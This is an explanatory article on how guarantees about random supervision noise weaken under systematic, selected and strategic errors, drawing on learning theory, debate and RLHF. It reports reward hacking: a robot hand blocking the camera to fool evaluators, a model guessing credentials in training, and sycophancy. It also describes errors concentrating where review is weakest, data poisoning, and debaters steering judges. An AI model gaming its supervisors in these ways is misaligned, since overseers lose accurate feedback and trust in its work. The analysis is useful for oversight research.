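# Which guarantees about random supervision noise carry over to strategic error

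## What random and strategic errors are

In machine learning, supervision means the labels, comparisons, rewards or verdicts that people use to train or judge an AI system. Supervision contains mistakes, as when annotators misread pictures, reviewers prefer the more confident of two wrong answers, or test programs accept broken code. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Many results in the field show that developers can train or check a system well despite such mistakes, but most of those results assume that the mistakes fall at random or follow a fixed formula. Only some of the guarantees still hold when the mistakes follow a pattern or when somebody chooses where they fall.

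### How supervision reaches a model

The simplest form of supervision is a label. A person labels a photograph "cat", for example, and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. For tasks without a short right answer, such as summarising a report, people compare two outputs and mark the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that crowd workers do this "preference selection" for current models too.

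Training needs far more judgments than people can supply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this shortage with a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to score outputs. The policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs) acted in a simulated world and was adjusted to raise its scores. At the same time, people compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, while the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. For nearly all of those hours, only the reward model scored the behaviour that the policy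 produced.

When a program can check an answer, developers often use a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) represents the verifier as a function V(x, y) that takes a question x and an output y and returns 1 or 0, and compares it with an ideal verifier V* that is always right. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a right one is a false negative.

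Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses such scores, makes rewarded behaviour more common, whether or not the reward was deserved. In one widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the learning signal for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are all wrong, but the verifier accepts one by mistake. That attempt gets a positive signal three times as large as the negative signal on each of the others, and the model shifts towards whatever set it apart. When such mistakes fall on unrelated attempts, the shifts point in different directions and largely cancel over many problems. But if the verifier always mistakenly accepts the attempt that contains a certain phrase, the shifts add up and the model learns to use that phrase.

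### Four kinds of error

A random error is a mistake whose chance depends only on the correct verdict, not on the particular question or answer. A teacher marking true-or-false tests makes random errors if she marks about one answer in fifty wrongly, whoever the pupil and whatever the question. Researchers often simulate careless supervisors this way. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts an earlier benchmark that simulates accidental mistakes by flipping preference labels with a fixed probability. Christiano and colleagues built a similar assumption into their reward model, a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. Under that assumption, the chance of choosing the worse of two clips is at least 5%, however bad that clip is.

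A systematic error is a mistake tied to some feature of the question or answer, so it recurs whenever that feature does. If a teacher's answer key has a misprint at question 7, every pupil who got question 7 right loses the mark, however carefully the teacher marks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check models more capable than themselves. Reward models also make systematic errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes much of this error to features that merely accompany good answers, and lists a bias towards length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the results.

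Training or search can make a supervisor's mistake common by favouring the behaviour that the mistake rewards. This selected error, usually called reward hacking, requires no intent. If a teacher unwittingly gives longer essays better marks, essays will get longer over the year even if no pupil works out why. OpenAI reports that in one of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was meant to pick things up learned instead to hold its hand between the objects and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video and fooled the human evaluators. More recently, some practice environments for computer use in the training of Claude Mythos 5.1 inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in environments outside the training set, and Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited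 loopholes at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. This compares only one pair of models under one protocol, and the survey calls it suggestive.

A strategic error is a mistake whose place or form someone chooses, using some knowledge of the check, so that the check misses it. For example, a pupil who knows that the teacher reads only the first and last pages puts copied passages in the middle.

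These categories overlap. "Random" and "systematic" describe how mistakes are spread over the possible questions, while "selected" and "strategic" describe how particular mistakes came to fill the sample. A selected or strategic error usually depends on an existing systematic one. An error is strategic rather than selected if its source knows about the check, which is hard to determine from outside when the source is a capable model. Anthropic screened its training runs for cases in which the model noted in its reasoning that it was being graded. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* cites recent evidence that reward hacking becomes more strategic as capability grows.

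### Why averaging removes random error

Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently on each answer. Out of 100 verdicts, about 10 will be wrong, give or take 3. Out of 10,000, about 1,000 will be wrong, give or take 30. The unpredictable part shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3 because mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other. The steady 10% error rate remains, but anyone who knows the rate can correct for it with arithmetic.

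Let p be the true share of right answers, ρ the flip rate and q the share that the checker accepts. The checker accepts right answers with probability 1 − ρ and wrong ones with probability ρ, so

q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p,

and therefore p = (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). With a flip rate of 10% and an acceptance share of 66%, the true share is (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80, or 70%. The price is precision, since the division also magnifies whatever chance variation is left in q. At a flip rate of 45% the divisor is 0.1, and the same precision takes roughly a hundred times as many verdicts as a perfect checker would need. At 50% the divisor is zero and the verdicts carry no information. Short of that, more data always helps. The formal noise models of learning theory extend the same idea from estimating a share to training a classifier.

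The calculation works only if the flip rate is constant among right answers and constant among wrong answers. Suppose that 70% of a system's answers are right, and that half of its wrong answers are persuasive enough for the checker to accept them every time. On everything else the checker still errs 10% of the time. The acceptance share is now 0.63 + 0.15 + 0.015, or 79.5%, and the formula gives 87% instead of the true 70%. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around 87% without correcting the estimate.

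Real preference data depart from the uniform rate in a similar way. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that noise varies substantially from sample to sample, and that annotators mostly agree when one response plainly violates a clear instruction.

Models do not always learn the patterns in a supervisor's errors, though. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) review evidence in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks fit simple rules first. If the intended behaviour is simpler for the model to represent than the supervisor's misjudgments, training may smooth out those misjudgments, including some that are not random. This fails when the mistake is itself a simple rule that explains a lot of the feedback. "Agree with the user" is such a rule, which is how they explain why sycophancy persists.

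### One reviewer, two error rates

An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong under a stated distribution of questions, and it can change when the distribution does. For example, one reviewer might always be right on 95 of 100 types of question and always wrong on the other 5. A second reviewer might err at random on 5% of questions, and be equally likely to err on every type. On a test that draws evenly from the 100 types, both reviewers have an expected score of 95%.

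| Where the questions come from | Reviewer with 5 weak types | Reviewer who slips at random |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all 100 types | 5% wrong | 5% wrong |
| One in ten from the weak types, the rest evenly | 14.5% wrong | 5% wrong |
| Evenly from 20 types that include the weak 5 | 25% wrong | 5% wrong |
| Only from the weak types | 100% wrong | 5% wrong |

Both reviewers stay the same in every row, and only the distribution of questions changes. Someone who knows the first reviewer's weak spots can raise its error rate from 5% to as much as 100% without changing any of its judgments. A questioner who knows nothing about the weak types does no better than an even draw, and one who has narrowed them down to 20 candidates reaches 25%.

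Selection can produce the same result without anyone picking questions. Suppose the 100 types are kinds of wrong answer, the reviewer accepts 5 of them, and each round of training doubles the odds that a wrong answer is one of the accepted kinds. The accepted kinds start as 5% of the model's wrong answers and rise to 63% after five rounds and 98% after ten.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute raises this problem for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. But μ might be the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters put to the judge, and the two can be very different. Debaters could concentrate their questions on a strange region where the human is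 mostly wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions would give no assurance about the debate.

Once someone knows which type of case supervision handles badly, the problem is often easy to fix. When a robot hand misled evaluators, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that they could judge depth. Irving's assumption concerns errors whose location nobody on the supervising side knows.

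### Three questions for every case

Whether a guarantee about random error carries over depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Who decides where the errors fall?
2. What does that party know when deciding?
3. What limits the number of errors?

Strategic errors, unlike random ones, are chosen by someone. The party choosing them is often not the supervisor, who may be honest and careful. For example, a data poisoner plants bad examples in a training set that others collected in good faith, and a debater steers the argument towards a point on which the judge is likely to be wrong. However, a labeller with an interest in the outcome, such as one who rates their own employer's product, is both the supervisor and the party choosing the errors.

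A trained policy can also produce strategic errors without any hostile aim. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and are not trying to sabotage it. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors concentrate where review is weakest. Adding reviewers helps less if they share the same biases.

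In *Handling adversarial errors*, Paul Christiano argues for planning for badly timed errors even when there is no apparent adversary. He notes that theory can often bound how many mistakes a learning system will make but gives very little information about when it will make them. A proof that depends on convenient timing therefore needs an additional assumption, and he sees no good candidates. He grants that methods that can't handle badly timed errors may still work in practice, but he thinks this weakness is a reason either to find an assumption that rules out the specific problem or to distrust the method.

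The chooser's knowledge can matter as much as the chooser's identity. A poisoner who must commit before the data exist is weaker than one who reads the data first. Irving's proposed remedy lets one debater overrule the human's answers on any fraction ε of questions, so the other side can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. The researcher Wei Dai asked in a comment whether the debater chooses these questions after seeing the one under debate. If so, even a strict cap on errors might exclude almost nothing, because the answers that bear on that question may be a tiny share of the total and the debater could overrule all of them.

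Caps also depend on what counts as one error. Christiano describes a system that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. It cannot learn from a mistake until feedback lands on one, so each "mistake" in the theorem corresponds to about 100 bad decisions in the world, and a bound of ten mistakes to about 1,000. The size of a cap can also be hard to justify. A commenter on Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε on questions for which no trusted answers exist. One suggestion was to have a sample of them judged with larger teams, more expertise and more time, which helps estimate ε if μ is known. Another was to raise the number of errors the protocol must tolerate until useful work starts to suffer, then lower it slightly. This bases ε on how much error tolerance is practical for the developer rather than on how often people are wrong.

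## Learning from corrupted data

Learning theorists have studied adversarial errors in training data since the 1980s. Most of their models cap the share of corrupted examples at a fixed rate η, and differ in what the adversary may change and what it knows when choosing the changes.

The usual setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner receives examples drawn independently from some distribution, each labelled by an unknown target rule. It must output a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. The learner may fail with a small probability δ, because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate this with a customs official who searches every traveller during training and must later recognise smugglers on sight. If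 the service wants to be 98% sure that training produces a rule that is right at least 80% of the time, then ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02.

### Random label flips

Angluin and Laird added random classification noise, which leaves the examples intact but flips each label independently with probability η, which must be below one half. In the customs example, a search occasionally misses a smuggler's stash or finds contraband that somebody else hid in an innocent traveller's bag.

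With clean data, a learner can discard any rule that disagrees with a single example. With noisy labels even the correct rule disagrees with some of them, so the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. Suppose a candidate rule gives the wrong answer on a share e of examples. It disagrees with the reported label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label has flipped. The total is

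e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and any rule with an error above ε disagrees more often by at least (1 − 2η)ε. Noise therefore narrows the gap between good and bad rules without changing their order, and a large enough sample reveals the order. To choose among N rules, the learner needs at most

2 ln(2N/δ) / ((1 − 2η)²ε²)

examples. For 1,000 candidate rules, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 3,300 examples at a flip rate of 10% and about 53,000 at 40%.

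Many algorithms measure how strongly each feature correlates with the label instead of comparing whole rules. If the two labels are +1 and −1, this correlation can be measured as the average product of feature and label. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the product, so flipping 10% of labels at random multiplies every correlation by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A true correlation of 0.50 is then measured as 0.40, and dividing by 0.8 restores it. The features keep the same ranking even without this correction.

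The remaining difficulty is computation. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, but they gave a fast algorithm for one important family of logical formulas. Many efficient learning algorithms now have versions that reach any desired accuracy at any flip rate safely below one half.

### Huber contamination

The statistician Peter Huber introduced a harsher model in 1964. Clean data come from a distribution P, the adversary picks any distribution Q, and the analyst receives independent draws from the mixture

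(1 − η)P + ηQ.

The adversary may know both P and the analyst's method, and may design Q to do as much damage as possible, but must choose the corruption before seeing the sample. Theorists call this an oblivious adversary. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before deciding what to corrupt.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that an adversary can make the error of the average as large as it likes by moving a single data point far enough. The median is much more robust. Suppose the clean values follow a standard normal distribution and the adversary places its 10% of the data far to the right. Half of all the data must lie to the left of the median, and only clean values lie there. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t, the median is the value t where 0.9 × Φ(t) = 0.5, so Φ(t) = 0.556 and t is about 0.14. *Bias robustness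 of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives the general formula for the largest possible shift, Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))), where η is the adversary's share of the data.

More data does not reduce this shift. With 100 data points, chance typically moves the median by another 0.14 in either direction. With a million points, this random error falls to 0.0014, but the median is still centered on the wrong value. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) states that, for η below one fifth, the squared error of the median is of order 1/n + η², where only the first term depends on the sample size n.

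A more sophisticated estimator would not do better. If two normal distributions have centres 0.28 apart, an adversary with a budget of 10% can add data to each wherever its density is lower than the other's, until both produce the same mixture. An analyst who sees that mixture cannot tell which centre is the true one, and any single estimate is at least 0.14 away from one of them. Knowing η does not help either, because the analyst does not know in which direction the adversary shifted the data. With random flips, the analyst knows how the errors distort the data and can undo the distortion.

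### Malicious noise

Valiant introduced worst-case errors into PAC learning in 1985. In his model of malicious noise, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η; otherwise, an adversary supplies any example with any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) give this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but not of future examples. They chose so strong an adversary mainly to account for hardware faults rather than sabotage, arguing that errors in a real computer system may be rare but that a fault can corrupt data in ways that are not well-behaved.

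"Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors" (Kearns and Li, 1993) proves that, for almost any family of rules, no learner can bring its error down to ε unless the rate of malicious errors, η, is below ε/(1 + ε). A learner that aims for 90% accuracy therefore cannot tolerate more than about 9% malicious errors, regardless of its computing power or how many examples it collects.

The proof constructs two worlds that look identical to the learner. Two rules agree that example v is positive, but the first rule also counts u as positive and w as negative, while the second does the reverse. In the first world the first rule is correct, and genuine positive examples are v 90% of the time and u 10% of the time. In the second world the second rule is correct, and they are v 90% of the time and w 10% of the time. Whenever the adversary supplies a positive example, it offers w in the first world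 and u in the second. If the adversary supplies an example with probability η = 1/11, the genuine u in the first world appears with probability 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11, the same as the false w. The second world gives the same frequencies, and a similar construction works for the negative examples. The learner can therefore only guess which world it is in, and a wrong guess means an error of at least 10% on one kind of example.

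A learner can still reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the flip rate is below 50%. Under malicious noise, where an adversary decides what the corrupted examples contain, the learner can tolerate a corruption rate only up to roughly its target error.

Kearns and Li also found a case in which random noise is no easier to handle than adversarial noise. The learner sees only positive examples, a few of which are really negatives, and knows only an upper limit on the noise rate. The bound ε/(1 + ε) then applies to random mistakes too, because the negatives may all happen to be the same example, as an adversary would have chosen. A data set that keeps only the answers a reviewer approved has this one-sided form.

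### Nasty noise

Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz defined the strongest of the standard models in 2002. Their nasty adversary reads the entire clean sample, chooses a fraction η of the examples, and replaces them with anything. Statisticians call the same model strong contamination. In a milder version, nasty classification noise, the adversary can change only the labels.

| Model | What changes | Who picks the affected examples | What the adversary knows |
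|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels | Chance | There is no adversary |
| Huber contamination | Whole examples | Chance | Clean distribution and method |
| Malicious noise | Whole examples | Chance | The same, plus all examples so far |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels | Adversary | The whole sample |
| Nasty noise (strong contamination) | Whole examples | Adversary | The whole sample |

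Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training examples concern a rare topic, and that η is 2%. A nasty adversary can replace all 20, which removes the topic from the data. A malicious adversary also writes about 20 examples, but these replace genuine examples chosen at random, and on average fewer than one of those concerns the rare topic. The adversary can add 20 misleading examples on the topic, but nearly all the genuine ones usually stay in the data.

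### How subsampling removes the advantage of seeing the data

For some procedures, an adversary who reads the data first (an adaptive adversary) is much stronger than one who must commit in advance (an oblivious adversary). *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a procedure that accepts a series of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a long enough series, an oblivious adversary who biases the coin hardly changes the chance of acceptance. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and make the procedure accept by changing at most 50 tosses, which is 0.5% of the data in a series of 10,000.

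"On the Power of Adaptivity in Statistical Adversaries" conjectures that random subsampling would remove the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the data before corrupting it. The learner collects more data than it needs, lets the adversary corrupt it, and then runs the original procedure on a random subsample. The paper proves the conjecture for adversaries who only add data. It also shows that algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages don't need subsampling.

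Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, first released in 2024 and revised in October 2026, proved the conjecture for every type of corruption. (This Valiant is Gregory, not Leslie.) Take any procedure that uses n examples. Collect m examples, let the adaptive adversary corrupt them, and run the procedure on n of them chosen at random. If m is of order

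n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴,

then whatever outcome the adaptive adversary tries to bring about, its best chance of success is within ε of an oblivious adversary's best chance against the original procedure. Here d is the number of values that the adversary can give to any one data point. If it can only delete a point or leave it alone, d is 2, and the same goes for flipping yes-or-no labels. If it can replace a point with anything, d is the number of possible data points, and ln d grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to write one down.

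A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary can change up to half of them. An adaptive adversary can flip every toss on the minority side, so the sample is all heads or all tails with equal probability. No single oblivious adversary can produce this result, because its tosses are independent, and independent tosses always match only if they always land on the same side. But choosing at random between two oblivious adversaries, one that makes every toss heads and one that makes every toss tails, produces exactly the same distribution of samples. A procedure that withstands each of the two also withstands the random choice between them, because its chance of failure is then the average of its chances of failing against each.

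Blanc and Valiant show that a random subsample of adaptively corrupted data is always close to some mixture of this kind. To find the mixture, they fix the values of k of the points. The pinning lemma, a result from statistical physics and computer science, implies that small groups of the remaining points are then almost independent, as they would be under an oblivious adversary. Fixing more points brings the rest closer to independence, but the resulting data sets may no longer resemble any that an oblivious adversary could produce within its budget. The remaining dependence becomes negligible when k is about n² ln d/ε². The budget mismatch contributes an error of roughly n√(k ln d/m), so m has to be about n²k ln d/ε², and substituting for k gives the bound above.

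The theorem is useful even to researchers who never subsample. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) analyses its learner against an oblivious adversary, where the examples are still independent and the mathematics is easier, and then uses the theorem to extend the guarantee to corruption of the sample itself. Blanc, Lange and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with a standard method for selecting relevant features. The method often failed when an adversary could read the data before adding to it, but succeeded when the adversary could not. Their result for added data implies that the method would have succeeded in the first case too if the data had been subsampled first.

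Blanc and Valiant also interpret their theorem to mean that hiding a data set from an adversary makes learning only slightly more robust than publishing it would. The choice of subsample, however, must stay secret until the corruption is over. If the full data set is 1,000 times the size of the subsample, a corruption budget of 1% covers ten times as many points as the subsample contains, so an adversary who could predict the choice could control every example that the procedure uses.

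### The remaining price of adaptivity

Equivalence up to a polynomial still allows large differences in practice. For n = 1,000, the factor n⁴ alone is a trillion. Nobody has shown that this much extra data is necessary, but some tasks do require at least some extra data.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies a signal detection problem. The data are points in D dimensions from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, and the tester must decide whether the centre is at the origin or at least a distance α away. With clean data, about √D/α² points are enough. With a corruption rate of η, and when D is much larger than the other quantities, the test needs about Dη³/α⁴ points against an oblivious adversary and Dη²/α⁴ against an adaptive one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the test therefore needs 1/η times as many points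 against the adaptive adversary as against the oblivious one, or 100 times as many at a corruption rate of 1%. The higher requirement holds even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so the ability to delete them does not explain the gap.

This difference matters less in practice because the method that achieves the lower figure is too slow to run on large problems. Canonne and colleagues also give strong evidence that every fast method needs the larger sample, even against an oblivious adversary. Estimating where the centre lies, rather than testing whether it is at the origin, takes about D/α² points whether or not the adversary is oblivious.

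The advantage of an adaptive adversary is easier to see in the problem of estimating how many values a source can produce. Suppose the source picks uniformly from an unknown set of values. An analyst can estimate the set's size from repeats, since a small set produces them sooner than a large one. Blanc and Valiant show that if the set could contain up to M values, about √M draws are enough when an oblivious adversary deletes data, but about M are needed when an adaptive adversary does, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million equally likely values, 20,000 draws contain about 200 matching pairs. An adaptive adversary sees the sample, so it can remove these repeats by deleting one member of each pair, which is only about 1% of the data. An oblivious adversary can't target the repeats because it doesn't know which values will repeat.

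When the domain is infinite, extra data may not be enough to make up for an adversary's adaptivity. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe a family of distributions that a learner can estimate from clean data, and even when an oblivious adversary adds bad data. Against an adaptive adversary who adds data, no sample size is enough, even if the learner's error is allowed to be any fixed multiple of the corrupted share. This is consistent with the subsampling theorem, whose bound grows with ln d and so gives no guarantee when the domain size d is infinite. Lechner and colleagues describe the task as somewhat contrived.

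At the other extreme, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that deciding which of two known distributions produced the data takes about as many samples against an adaptive adversary as against an oblivious one. This holds as long as the comparison allows the two corruption rates to differ by a factor of two.

### When deleting examples matters

Subsampling deals with what the nasty adversary knows, but this adversary can still remove genuine examples of its choice, which the malicious adversary cannot do. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examines how much this matters to efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It matters little to learners with unlimited time, because a brute-force search for the rule that disagrees with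 the fewest examples reaches an error proportional to η under either kind of noise.

For efficient learners, whether malicious and nasty noise are equivalent depends on whether the learner must cope with every possible distribution of examples. If it must, the two are essentially equivalent. Any family of rules that can be learned efficiently with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η. This is because a nasty adversary can be treated as one that first removes some data and then adds some. A malicious adversary also adds data, and removing data amounts to drawing the examples from a different distribution, which the learner can already handle.

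A learner that relies on a particular distribution loses this protection, and the gap between malicious and nasty noise can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a learning problem that an efficient learner solves to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner gets even 51% of the answers right under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

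The construction hides a secret key in the data. Some examples encode the key with an error-correcting code, and the others have labels that are computed from the key but look random to anyone without it. Suppose a genuine example shows that a bit of the code is 1. The malicious adversary can't remove that example, so it adds another showing 0. The learner sees the contradiction and knows that somebody tampered with the bit, but not what its value was. The code tolerates many such unknown bits and still gives the learner a short list of possible keys, which the learner tests on the other examples. The nasty adversary instead changes the 1 to a 0, which leaves no contradiction. Since the code words contain very few 1s, a small budget is enough to turn them all into rows of zeros, and the learner can no longer recover the key.

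This problem is artificial, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open when natural problems have a similar gap. But they identify a broad group of algorithms for which the gap is small. An algorithm "ignores contradictory examples" if adding the same example twice, once with each label, never changes its output. Algorithms that rely only on correlations with the label do this, because the contributions of the two copies cancel. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because the malicious adversary needs two examples to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the genuine example and one to add the false one. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no better factor is possible in general.

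Practitioners often make an unreliable learner reliable by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and keeping the model that does best on a held-out part. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this method can fail under nasty noise, because an adversary who has seen all the data can coordinate its corruptions across the parts, including the held-out one. They replace it with a more elaborate method that works and remains efficient.

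### Error floors

All of the worst-case models leave some error that no amount of data removes. The amount depends partly on whether the learned rule must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same question. The minimum error for deterministic rules under each model has been known for decades. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows how much lower the minimum is when the rule may answer at random or, equivalently, report a probability. The percentages below are for η = 10%.

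| Type of noise | Floor with fixed answers | Floor with randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η), or 11.1% | half of that, or 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution | 2η, or 20% | 1.5η, or 15% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 2η, or 20% | η, or 10% |
| Nasty classification noise | 2η, or 20% | η, or 10% |

The factor of two for fixed answers comes from questions that occur very often. Suppose a single question makes up 20% of the data. An adversary with a 10% budget can change half of that question's labels, so that "yes" and "no" appear equally often whichever is correct. A rule that always gives the same answer will be wrong on the full 20% in one of the two cases, while a rule that tosses a coin each time is wrong on 10% on average in both. If no question makes up a large share of the data, the learner can toss the coin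 once for each question and keep the result, which gives a fixed rule with about the same error.

The two rows for nasty noise also show how much reliable information about the examples helps when the labels are unreliable. A learner that knows the distribution of the examples can reduce its error to η instead of 1.5η. Blanc shows that the learner doesn't need a complete description of that distribution, because a clean sample of unlabelled examples is enough if it is somewhat larger than the labelled sample. Nobody has yet found an equally fast algorithm for this case.

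### Limits of the theorems

For most purposes, guarantees weaken most when errors go from random to worst-case. When 10% of labels are flipped at random, enough data brings the error as close to zero as the learner wants, but a Huber adversary who corrupts 10% of the data without seeing any of it causes an error that more data can't remove. Letting the adversary read the sample too often makes little further difference. As Canonne and colleagues note, estimating a mean takes about the same amount of data either way, and the same appears to hold for a range of other estimation problems. The exceptions include some testing and counting tasks and a task on an infinite domain. Efficient learners designed for one distribution can do much worse when the adversary may also choose which genuine examples to remove. A developer worried about strategic errors therefore usually gains more from reducing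 η than from keeping the data secret.

That advice depends on η having a limit. A limit is plausible when a poisoner controls a known fraction of the contributors to a preference data set, but much less plausible for human errors in a debate, where the debaters steer the questions. For the reviewer with 5 weak types of question, η rises from 5% to 25% if those types grow to a quarter of the data. The floor for fixed answers under nasty noise then rises from 10% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Kearns and Li concluded that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if somebody reliably keeps their rate low, but their theorems don't ensure a low rate, so whoever collects the data has to.

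The guarantees also assume that the learner cooperates with the supervisor: it draws its subsample honestly, looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements and reports what it finds. But a model whose own outputs are under review helps determine which examples the reviewer sees, and therefore which mistakes enter the data. The guarantees also cover only average error on the distribution that produced the training examples, and Kearns and Li note that a learner can safely ignore examples that are very rare in that distribution. A model whose errors are scattered and a model that is wrong only on the tenth of questions where it has something to gain can both meet a 10% bound on average error.

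## Inferring a reward from noisy human choices

Learning theorists usually treat a label as right or wrong. When a person compares two summaries, developers also want to know how much better one is than the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the person's choices to infer a reward for each output, a number that represents the output's value to that person. This inference requires a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people make mistakes at random, and make fewer when the difference in value is larger.

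### Reading values from choices

The Boltzmann model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model when it concerns pairs, gives the chance that a person prefers output A to output B as

P = e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(B))).

Here r is the reward and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the better one. Dividing P by the chance of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives

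ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(r(A) − r(B)).

The log-odds of the choice are therefore β times the difference in value. Developers can't separate β from the scale of the rewards using choices alone, so they usually set β to 1. With unlimited comparisons, they know P for every pair and can then work out every difference. Only a constant remains unknown, because adding 10 to every reward changes neither the choices nor which output is best.

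In tasks with many steps, people compare whole sequences of events. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that Boltzmann choices then determine the total reward of each sequence (its return) up to a constant. The choices may not determine how the reward divides among the steps, but the best policy depends only on the returns. The result holds only if the person sees everything that happened in both sequences.

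Randomness in a person's choices makes it possible to infer how much better one option is than another. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better option every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so their choices reveal only how the options rank. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about a person's reward than perfectly rational behaviour.

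### Flips that follow a feature

Suppose β is 1 and A is worth 2 more than B. The person then picks A 88.1% of the time. If a careless clerk flips 10% of the records at random, A wins 0.9 × 88.1% + 0.1 × 11.9%, or 80.5%, of the recorded comparisons. The usual correction for a known flip rate recovers the 88.1%, and therefore the gap of 2. Ignoring the flips shrinks the inferred gaps but preserves their order, so a true gap of 2 becomes 1.42 and a true gap of 5 becomes 2.14. Developers can estimate the flip rate from comparisons with an obvious winner, where nearly every record favoring the other option is a flip.

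Suppose instead that the same number of flips all favour a confident tone. There are 10,000 comparisons, each between two answers whose rewards differ by 2. In 8,000 of them, both answers have the same tone. In the other 2,000, only the worse answer sounds confident. Without flips, the better answer would win 1,762 of those 2,000. Annotators impressed by the tone flip 1,000 of these votes, so the better answer wins only 762. A reward model with one term for quality and one for tone learns the following values.

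| Flips | Value of quality | Value of confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 at random, uncorrected | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1,000 at random, corrected for a 10% rate | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 towards the confident answer, uncorrected | 2 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 towards the confident answer, corrected for a 10% rate | 3.71 | 4.32 |

Nobody values a confident tone for its own sake, but it now earns more reward than the difference in quality, so a worse answer that sounds confident outscores a better one that doesn't. The correction for random flips doesn't help, because it assumes flips among the 8,000 comparisons that had none and so exaggerates the values of both tone and quality.

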